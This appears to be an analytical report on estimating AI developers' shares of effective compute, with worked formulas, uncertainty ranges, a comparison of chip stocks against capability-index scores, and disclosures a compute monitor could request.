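A training threshold also applies to a single run, so it doesn't count the chips a developer uses for experiments or for serving customers. A second rule in Biden's executive order came closer to measuring what a company holds by requiring companies to report computing clusters above a certain speed. But a company could have had a large share of the world's chips spread across many clusters that were each below that speed.

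## Calculating an effective-compute share, with a worked example

To calculate a share of effective compute, an analyst multiplies five numbers for each developer and divides the result by the total for all developers:

Sᵢ = HᵢOᵢFᵢUᵢEᵢ / Σⱼ HⱼOⱼFⱼUⱼEⱼ

- H is the developer's stock of chips in H100e.
- O is the fraction of those chips that are operating. It is 1 if the chip count came from the power that running data centres use.
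- F is the fraction of operating chips that do frontier work.
- U is utilisation.
- E is software efficiency relative to one developer chosen as the standard, whose E is 1.

The peak speed of an H100 and the running time are the same for everyone, so they cancel. What counts as frontier work depends on the question. F should exclude the chips that serve users when measuring capacity to train, but include them when measuring a lab's total capacity.

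### Turning a software lead into a multiplier

Outsiders can seldom measure E. They may still have an estimate of how many months one developer's methods are ahead of another's, and an estimate of how fast methods improve. Let r be the factor by which efficiency grows each year and L the leader's software lead in years. At date t the leader's efficiency is proportional to r^t. The follower uses methods from L years earlier, so its efficiency is proportional to r^(t − L). Dividing one by the other gives

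leader's efficiency ÷ follower's efficiency = r^L

If capability per FLOP grows 10× a year, a four-month lead multiplies it by 10^(1/3), or about 2.15. At 3× a year, the multiplier is 1.44.

This assumes that methods improve steadily, which they may not do over a few months. In the fit by Mertens and colleagues, shared methods became 7.8 times as efficient between the first period (the year to September 2023) and the second (the next nine months), but did not improve further in the third, which ran to March 2025. The standard errors are too wide to rule out some progress then, but the value of a four-month lead could still vary greatly from year to year.

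It also assumes that better methods help by the same factor at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual model, capability = A × T, with an extreme alternative. T is training compute, and A is whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here better methods raise a developer's capability only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the developer gets more chips. If two developers with a 2.8:1 ratio of compute had both reached this limit, their ratio on this index would be 2.8², or 7.8:1, and a larger software lead would not help the smaller one. Nobody thinks the real relationship is this extreme, but a lead that a small developer has shown only on small models may be worth more or less than r^L at a larger scale.

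### Estimating the multiplier without a lead

An analyst who knows the training compute of both developers' models can skip r and L. On Ho and colleagues' multi-benchmark scale, two models with equal training compute and a capability gap of ΔC differ in efficiency by a factor of exp(ΔC/k), where k is the capability gained per unit increase in the natural log of compute. The ten best models on that scale were within about 0.2 units of each other. If two models 0.2 apart had used the same compute, the better one's methods would be 3.3 times as efficient at the average k of 0.168. The factor would be 2.7 with the Llama 2 family's k and 5.3 with Llama 3.1's.

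That gap is an average over many kinds of task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability, and worse on one that uses images. Anthropic's multiplier for coding would therefore be higher than its general one.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues gives a factor for each developer, 10^(δ/β), where δ is the developer's effect on the log-odds of a correct answer and β is the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. For OpenAI, δ is 0.805 and β is 0.789, so OpenAI gets 10.5 times as much from its compute as small developers do. But δ has a standard error of 0.692, and lowering or raising δ by that amount changes the factor to 1.4 or 79, even if β is exactly right.

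The factors also depend on which models are in the sample. Across all 809 models, Microsoft is 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek, and OpenAI is 1.7 times as efficient as Google. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, the first ratio falls to 1.3 and the second rises to 4.0. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar numbers of chips at the end of 2025, so switching from the full sample to the large models would raise OpenAI's share of their combined effective compute from 65 to 81 percent. The large models are more relevant to a stock of chips, but much of the compute data for large proprietary models comes from one website's estimates, and the study leaves out reasoning models. The factors are a useful check on r^L but are too unstable to replace it.

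### Two developers with 80 and 20 units of chips

Suppose developer A has 80 units of chips and developer B has 20, all of them operating. A belongs to a large company that also runs advertising and cloud services, so A gives 45 percent of its chips to frontier work, while B gives 90 percent. A's utilisation is 35 percent and B's is 25 percent.

| Step | A | B | Ratio | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
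| Chips | 80 | 20 | 4:1 | 80% |
| Chips doing frontier work | 36 | 18 | 2:1 | 67% |
| After utilisation | 12.6 | 4.5 | 2.8:1 | 74% |

If their software is equally efficient, 74 percent is also A's share of effective compute. If it isn't, the ratio of 2.8 has to be multiplied by r^L when B trails, or divided by it when B leads:

| B's software | Yearly progress | Calculation | Ratio | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
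| Four months behind | 3× | 2.8 × 1.44 | 4.0:1 | 80% |
| Four months behind | 10× | 2.8 × 2.15 | 6.0:1 | 86% |
| Four months ahead | 3× | 2.8 ÷ 1.44 | 1.9:1 | 66% |
| Four months ahead | 10× | 2.8 ÷ 2.15 | 1.3:1 | 57% |

In the first row, A's share is back at 80 percent, which matches its share of the chips only by coincidence. A's other businesses lowered its share, and its better utilisation and software raised it again by the same amount. An analyst who used only the chip count would get the wrong share once A moved more chips to its AI lab.

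With more than two developers, the calculation needs a figure for each one's lead over the standard. This example corrects chip counts only for differences in methods. OpenAI had 28 percent of the chips used by the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. If its methods were four months ahead of all four rivals', its share of effective compute would be 36 percent with methods improving 3× a year and 46 percent with methods improving 10× a year. If its methods were four months behind, its share would be 22 percent at the 3× rate and 16 percent at the 10× rate.

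### The lead that makes up for fewer chips

The smaller developer draws level when its software advantage equals the larger one's hardware advantage. If R is the hardware ratio after every correction except software, that happens when r^L = R, so the break-even lead is

L = ln R / ln r

For A and B, R is 2.8. B needs a lead of about 17 months at 2.1× a year, 11 months at 3×, and 5 months at 10×. The 2.1× rate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The table gives the lead in months for some other ratios. The OpenAI rows are based on the chips each developer was using at the end of 2025.

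| Hardware ratio | 2.1× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1:1 (OpenAI and DeepMind) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5:1 (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2.8:1 (A and B) | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| 10:1 | 37 | 25 | 12 |

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind in chips is equivalent to two to seven weeks of software progress. Outsiders can't estimate any developer's software lead that closely, so they can't tell from chip counts which of the two has more effective compute. A tenfold hardware advantage is much more reliable evidence. Even if software progress multiplied effective compute by 10 each year, the smaller developer would need methods a full year ahead to catch up.

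When nobody knows L, the break-even lead is more useful than an adjusted share because a reader can judge whether a lead that long is plausible. But it depends heavily on r. If the published rates overstate the exponent of yearly progress by a factor of nine, as in Whitfill's first-pass estimate, the break-even lead is nine times as long. B's 11 months at 3× a year would become more than eight years, and A's 74 percent would hardly need correcting for software.

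One value of r may not suit both developers either. Forethought calculated doubling times of about 7 months along the compute frontier and 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. A four-month lead would multiply effective compute by 1.5 at the first rate and by 1.2 at the second. Leading developers' training runs are all far larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the difference between A and B should be smaller than the gap between these multipliers, though it would still favour A.

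### Carrying the uncertainty through

The simplest way to see how much each input matters is to calculate the share with a low and a high value of that input while keeping the others at their best guesses. Setting every input to its worst value at once gives too wide a range, because independent errors rarely all push the share in the same direction.

Suppose the analyst is 90 percent confident that the chip ratio is right within a factor of 1.3, the ratio of frontier fractions within 1.4, and the ratio of utilisations within 1.5. If all three were off in the same direction, the hardware ratio could be anywhere from 1.0:1 to 7.6:1. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetric in logarithms, the combined factor is

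exp(√((ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 1.8

The 90 percent range for the hardware ratio is then 1.6:1 to 5.0:1, which puts A's share between 61 and 83 percent.

Software is harder to include this way because L is an exponent, so a simulation is easier. The analyst draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates A's share, and repeats this several thousand times. For r, Epoch AI's best guess of 10× and its 80 percent interval of 2× to 50× are a reasonable choice. For L, suppose the analyst has no idea who is ahead, but is 90 percent confident that the gap is no more than six months either way. The middle 90 percent of the results would be:

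| What is uncertain | Ratio of A to B | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only, equal software | 1.6:1 to 5.0:1 | 61–83% |
| Hardware and software lead, with r fixed at 10× | 0.8:1 to 10:1 | 43–91% |
| Hardware, software lead and r | 0.7:1 to 12:1 | 40–92% |

B has more effective compute in about one draw in ten. Software accounts for about five sixths of the variance in the log ratio, even though the analyst allowed for sizeable errors in all three hardware inputs.

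Most of that uncertainty comes from the software lead, L. The logarithm of r^L is L × ln r, so the effect of an error in ln r is proportional to L. When L is near zero, even a very wide range for r changes little, as the last two rows of the table show. Narrowing the range for the lead to two months either way, with r still uncertain, would narrow A's range to about 57 to 85 percent. r matters more when one side is known to be well ahead. If B trailed by exactly four months and the hardware figures were exact, raising r from 2× to 50× a year would raise A's share from 78 to 91 percent.

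The draws have to account for correlations between inputs. If A and B buy similar chips and take equally long to install them, an error in the estimated delay affects both, so it should be drawn once and applied to both. Separate draws would overstate the uncertainty in the share.

Errors in the utilisation and software estimates can also be linked. Suppose an analyst estimates the compute behind B's latest model from its chips, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation, then estimates B's software efficiency from the model's scores. If the true utilisation is half what the analyst assumed, B trained the model with half as much compute, so its methods are twice as efficient as they seemed. The two errors cancel when the analyst multiplies the factors together. Drawing the factors independently would ignore this and make the range too wide. The errors don't cancel if the training compute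 came from the 6ND rule.

An analyst who derives the software lead from two matched models has to assume a rate of progress, r, and must use the same r in the share formula. At 10× a year, for example, the match between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 implied a seven-month lead for Kimi's methods and an efficiency ratio of 3.8. At 3× a year, the same match implies a 21-month lead and a ratio of 6.8. Combining the seven-month lead with the 3× rate gives a ratio of 1.9, which is wrong under either assumption.

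### Common errors and how they show

**Multiplying overlapping gains** overstates B's multiplier. An analyst might look up the published gain from each of B's private improvements and multiply them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the gains from four changes to the Transformer multiply to 3.55×, but their measured joint gain was only 1.33×. If B alone had those changes, the product would put B ahead of A, with A's share at 44 percent, while the measured gain would leave A with 68 percent. The same paper multiplies its measured 7.9× by other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts, datasets and tokenisers to get 75.8×. The paper reasonably uses this as a rough ceiling, but it would be a poor estimate of a developer's multiplier. A long list of small gains whose product exceeds any gain seen in the developer's models is a sign of this error. Multiplying by a separate factor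 for data also overstates the multiplier if r^L already includes data.

A capability lag, such as the four months by which Epoch AI finds that open-weight models trail closed ones, may come partly from having fewer chips, so it can't serve as L. Suppose B matches A's models four months late, using 2.8 times less training compute, and methods improve 10× a year. With equal methods B would be 5.4 months late, so its methods must be slightly better than A's. The correct ratio of effective compute is 2.15:1, and A's share is 68 percent. An analyst who uses the four months as L counts the compute gap twice and gets 6.0:1 and 86 percent. Converting that ratio back into a delay reveals the mistake, because it implies that B is more than nine months late instead of four.

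**Mixing reference algorithms.** If A's multiplier is measured against an LSTM and B's against a dense Transformer, the two multipliers have different units. Using the paper's estimates for 2023, two developers with identical mixture-of-experts models could have very different multipliers, one in the hundreds or thousands and the other 2. A smaller mismatch is easier to overlook, such as using a 2023 baseline for one developer and a 2024 baseline for the other. To test for a mismatch, the analyst recalculates both multipliers against a third method. If gains don't depend on scale, the share should stay the same, and a large change means the original multipliers had different baselines.

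**Comparing different dates.** Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate a stock doubles in six months, so counting A's chips in December and B's in June would double A's apparent lead from 2.8:1 to 5.6:1 and raise its share from 74 to 85 percent. The sources usually reveal the mismatch, when one figure comes from an annual report and another from a later announcement. Even a correctly dated share soon goes out of date. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute, grow a third faster than the world total, and double their share in about two and a half years. The software lead should have the same date as the chip count.

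The worked example gives A a share of 73.7 percent before any software correction, but the decimal is meaningless. Narrow statistical intervals can create the same false precision. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports fitted slopes with 95 percent intervals of at most ±0.001. Yet changing the difference between two of those slopes by a quarter moves the estimated total gain from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×. The researchers expect most of the uncertainty to come from tuning, data and the assumed minimum loss, which the intervals leave out. A range that includes only fitting error is almost always too narrow. One sign of this is that another reasonable choice of sample or reference gives an answer outside the range.

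### What to report

An analyst should publish the raw share, so that readers can apply their own corrections, along with the adjusted range and the assumption that affects the range most. The range needs a date and a stated group of developers, because the same stock of chips can be 28 percent of what five American companies hold together and 9 percent of the world's total.

For the invented case, a good report would read: "A has 80 percent of the two developers' chips and probably 40 to 92 percent of their effective compute. The range depends mostly on the difference between their software, which we assumed to be at most six months either way. If methods improve tenfold a year and our hardware figures are right, B would match A's effective compute with a software lead of about five months."

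## Checking the estimate against the models developers produced

If compute determines capability, the developer with the most compute should release the best models. An analyst can test this by comparing each developer's stock of chips with the scores of the models it releases over the following months, since chips that run experiments in January contribute to models released in spring or summer.

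The table pairs the compute each developer was using at the end of a year with its best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by 1 September of the next year. The scores come from Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026. The compute figures, in millions of H100e, are Epoch AI's median estimates for each developer.

| Developer | Chips, end of 2024 | Best score by September 2025 | Chips, end of 2025 | Best score by September 2026 |
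|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 1.74 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 145.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1.58 | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 144.4 (Claude Opus 4.1) | 1.19 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Meta | 0.25 | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 1.00 | 155.2 (Muse Spark 1.2) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 146.9 (Grok 4) | 0.62 | 156.2 (Grok 4.6) |

Among the ten possible pairs of the five developers, the one with more chips had the better model in five pairs in the first year, no better than chance, and in seven in the second. Ranking developers by raw compute correctly placed OpenAI above DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI in 2026, but it also placed DeepMind above Anthropic, whose model scored more than five points higher than DeepMind's.

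Some of these rankings are fragile. Anthropic was fourth on 1 September 2025, but four weeks later it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 146.93 and would have put it second, 0.02 points ahead of SpaceXAI. In 2026 the 90 percent intervals for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap almost completely, and those for the best Google, Meta and SpaceXAI models overlap too. The evidence is stronger that OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of the other three. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so DeepMind's 4.6-point gap to OpenAI was about four months of progress.

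### How large a gap compute should produce

A ranking doesn't show whether the gaps are the right size. For that, the analyst needs to know how many points extra compute is worth. The ECI is a rescaled version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the original scale and 20 points apart on the ECI. The average slope in the Llama families, 0.168 units for each unit of the natural log of training compute, therefore becomes

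0.168 × 20 / 0.84 = 4.0 ECI points

Twice the training compute should add 4.0 × ln 2, or about 2.8 points. The slopes of the individual families give 2.0 to 3.3. If each developer put the same fraction of its chips into its best model and had equally good methods, the gaps to OpenAI in 2026 should have looked like this:

| Developer | Chips relative to OpenAI's | Expected gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
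| Google DeepMind | 91% | 0.4 points | 4.6 points |
| Anthropic | 68% | 1.5 points | 0.8 points ahead |
| Meta | 57% | 2.2 points | 6.5 points |
| SpaceXAI | 35% | 4.2 points | 5.6 points |

Even SpaceXAI, with about a third of OpenAI's chips, should trail by only 4.2 points. The 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is almost six points wide, which corresponds to more than a fourfold range of compute. The interval for o1 in 2024 was under three points wide. The index therefore can't reliably detect the differences in compute among these five developers. Because the scale is logarithmic in compute, two developers with very different effective compute could get nearly equal scores.

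### What could explain the mismatches

Anthropic did better than its compute would suggest. According to Epoch AI, its cloud bills were just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, yet by September 2026 its best model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's. Better software is the obvious explanation, but the size of the advantage depends on the measure of compute. The spending ratio of 42 percent predicts that Anthropic would trail OpenAI by 3.5 points. The ratio of chips predicts a gap of 1.5 points, and the ratio of R&D compute alone, about 82 percent, predicts 0.8. Anthropic's apparent efficiency advantage could therefore be between 1.5-fold and 2.9-fold, before accounting for error in the scores.

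Timing could also explain part of it. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic may have finished Claude Fable 5 with more compute than the December count shows. But OpenAI was also expanding quickly, so timing is an explanation only if Anthropic grew faster.

A model's score also depends on which tests the index includes. Ho and colleagues describe an analysis by Greg Burnham that found two main patterns in benchmark scores, general capability and "Claudiness", Burnham's term for strong coding combined with weaker vision and mathematics. Adding more coding tests to an index would widen Anthropic's lead, and adding more vision tests would reduce it. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field.

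**DeepMind** trailed by over four points in both years, despite having about as many chips as OpenAI. If it had only 1.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, compute would explain 2.2 of the 4.6 points. How Google allocates its chips could explain more of the gap, because DeepMind's figure includes the chips that run Gemini in Google Search and other consumer products. Google's best model in the data was also from Flash, its smaller and cheaper line. Its most recent Pro model was from February, and Google may have had a stronger one that it hadn't released.

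DeepMind's position also depends on the date. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the model led the index by 2.8 points over OpenAI's best model. An analyst who made the comparison that week would have concluded that DeepMind had the better software.

**Meta** had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024, but the following September its best model, Llama 4 Maverick, was 17 points behind. Errors in the chip count can't explain this gap. Even if Meta's AI lab had only 124,000 H100e, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, compute would explain just 4.5 points. Unlike the leading models, Maverick didn't reason at length before answering. If reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in compute, its absence would account for about nine points. Meta also never released Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model it had disclosed, which it trained on 32,000 H100s.

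Meta then hired many researchers for a new lab, whose first model, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 in April 2026, nearly 20 points more than Llama 4 Maverick a year earlier. Meta's existing chips may have become much more productive with a better team and better methods, in which case part of the 2025 mismatch was a delay between buying chips and learning to use them.

**SpaceXAI** had the fewest chips at the end of 2024 but the second-best model by the following September. It probably had few users to serve, so it could put a larger fraction of its chips into training. Epoch AI believes SpaceXAI spent less on running models than on R&D in 2024. By 2026, its gap to OpenAI was only slightly larger than compute alone predicts.

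### Why the remainder isn't efficiency

If differences in software account for everything that differences in chip counts don't, the extra 4.2 points in DeepMind's gap mean that its methods were e^(−4.2/4.0), or 35 percent, as efficient as OpenAI's. The same calculation gives 34 percent for Meta, 71 percent for SpaceXAI and 178 percent for Anthropic.

The analyst calculated each developer's efficiency figure from the scores behind the 2026 ranking, so multiplying the figure by the developer's chips gives an estimate of effective compute that matches the ranking perfectly. The match is not evidence that the estimate is accurate. Shuffling the five scores at random and repeating the procedure would produce new efficiency figures and another perfect match.

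Such a figure can be far from actual software efficiency, as it is for SpaceXAI. For 2025, the calculation puts SpaceXAI's methods at 87 percent of the efficiency of OpenAI's, but the training compute of GPT-5 and Grok 4 suggests that OpenAI's methods were about five times as efficient. Both figures can be accurate because they measure different things. SpaceXAI seems to have made up for less efficient training by using a much larger fraction of its chips on one model, and the figure based on its whole stock of chips combines the two effects.

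Mertens and colleagues avoid this confusion by using each model's own training compute instead of the developer's stock of chips. But their company factors include anything else that systematically helps a developer, such as better datasets, fine-tuning or stronger models to learn from. A single efficiency figure for a company also leaves out large differences between individual models. Compute, date and developer together leave 32 to 47 percent of the variation in scores unexplained, depending on the sample. On a mathematics test, the spread in this unexplained efficiency grows from 41-fold to 186-fold.

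A fairer test is to estimate efficiency from one set of models and use it to predict the next. The two years in the first table allow a rough version:

| Developer | Apparent efficiency in 2025 (OpenAI = 1) | Apparent efficiency in 2026 (OpenAI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Anthropic | 0.46 | 1.8 |
| Meta | 0.02 | 0.34 |

The 2025 efficiency figures would have improved the 2026 predictions for SpaceXAI and DeepMind, but made those for Anthropic and Meta much worse. Across the four developers, predictions of the gap to OpenAI based on raw chip counts are off by an average of 3.1 points. Adding the 2025 efficiency figures raises the average error to 4.4 points. Meta accounts for most of the added error, and without it the corrected predictions are slightly better than the raw ones. A developer's apparent efficiency in the previous year may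 therefore be useful for prediction if its team and priorities have stayed the same, but not if it has just rebuilt its lab.

### What five developers can't show

Meta's 2025 result is enough to rule out the idea that chip counts alone determine which model is best. But the comparison can't establish how much compute matters. If chip counts had nothing to do with scores, ranking the five developers by chip count would still put at least seven of the ten pairs in the same order as their scores about 24 percent of the time. Only nine or ten matching pairs would be significant at the 5 percent level. The second year also adds less evidence than it seems to, because it covers the same five companies.

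The analyst also cannot separate the explanations, because there is only one score for each developer, and the developer's software, allocation, timing and choice of what to release are all at least partly unknown. Adding those factors to the equation would leave more unknowns than observations.

A more serious problem is that these five developers are in the sample because they have a lot of compute. Epoch AI describes them as probably the most compute-rich in the world, "though not necessarily the leaders in model quality". The largest stock is less than three times the smallest, whereas in the data used by Mertens and colleagues, models at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. At 4.0 points per unit of log compute, a 1,321-fold difference implies a gap of 29 points, which would be easy to see even with large differences in software.

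Compute matters most for entering the field, but this sample contains no evidence about entry. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours. A company with 1,000 H100s would need three and a half years to repeat it. SpaceXAI's end-2025 chip stock could supply the same chip-hours in about two days, and OpenAI's could in less than one. A million extra chips may make little difference to how OpenAI and SpaceXAI compare on the index, but a start-up needs at least a few thousand to train such a model in a useful time.

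Adding a Chinese developer widens the range of the comparison. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes the leading Chinese labs as globally competitive with fewer resources, but doesn't yet include compute estimates for them. Z.ai has published its spending, however. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, and OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic, so OpenAI spent more than 24 times as much as Z.ai. If spending is a fair guide to chips, Z.ai's best model should trail OpenAI's best by at least 12.7 points. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 in June 2026, which is 9.7 points behind.

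Most of Z.ai's gap is therefore what we would expect from its small budget. Good engineering or distillation could explain why the gap isn't larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher, at 157.3, slightly above Google's best model, but there is no comparable estimate of Moonshot's compute. Choosing the highest-scoring Chinese developer after seeing the results would also make compute look less important than it is, because the small developers that failed don't attract attention.

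### What a monitor should ask for

**Training-compute disclosures** would help most, because outsiders already have scores for released models but lack some of the compute figures. Epoch AI's data for the index, for example, gives no training-compute figure for Claude Opus 4.1. For each model, the developer would report the FLOP used in pre-training and post-training, along with any compute used for teacher models and synthetic data. Suppose Google revealed that Gemini 3.7 Flash took a quarter of GPT-5.5 Pro's training compute. That difference alone would predict a 5.5-point gap in their scores, so Google's methods would look slightly better than OpenAI's instead of only 35 percent as efficient. A developer could give such figures to an auditor without publishing them.

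Independent evaluations of internal models would show how far the best unreleased model is ahead of the public one. The evaluator needs to know when training finished, or a delay in releasing the model will look like slow progress. *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the institute, gives evidence that such evaluations are feasible, reporting that Epoch AI and METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release. The page also reports that Anthropic keeps its own version of the capabilities index, built mostly on internal benchmarks, and that its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. A monitor should therefore use the same tests for every developer.

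**Results at matched compute** measure software much more directly. Two developers could each train a model with, say, 10²⁴ FLOP and let an outside evaluator score both on private tests. If one model scored four points higher on the ECI, its developer's methods would be about 2.7 times as efficient by the slope used above. Repeating the comparison with a different amount of compute would show whether the advantage grows with scale. But each developer would have to devote compute to a model it may not want to sell, and might be reluctant to use its best methods if the results could leak.

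The time it takes to replicate a result shows how long an advantage lasts. The monitor should record when a second developer matches the first, how much training compute each used, and whether the second had access to the first's outputs or released weights. Without those details, the monitor can't tell whether the second developer lagged in software or lacked chips.
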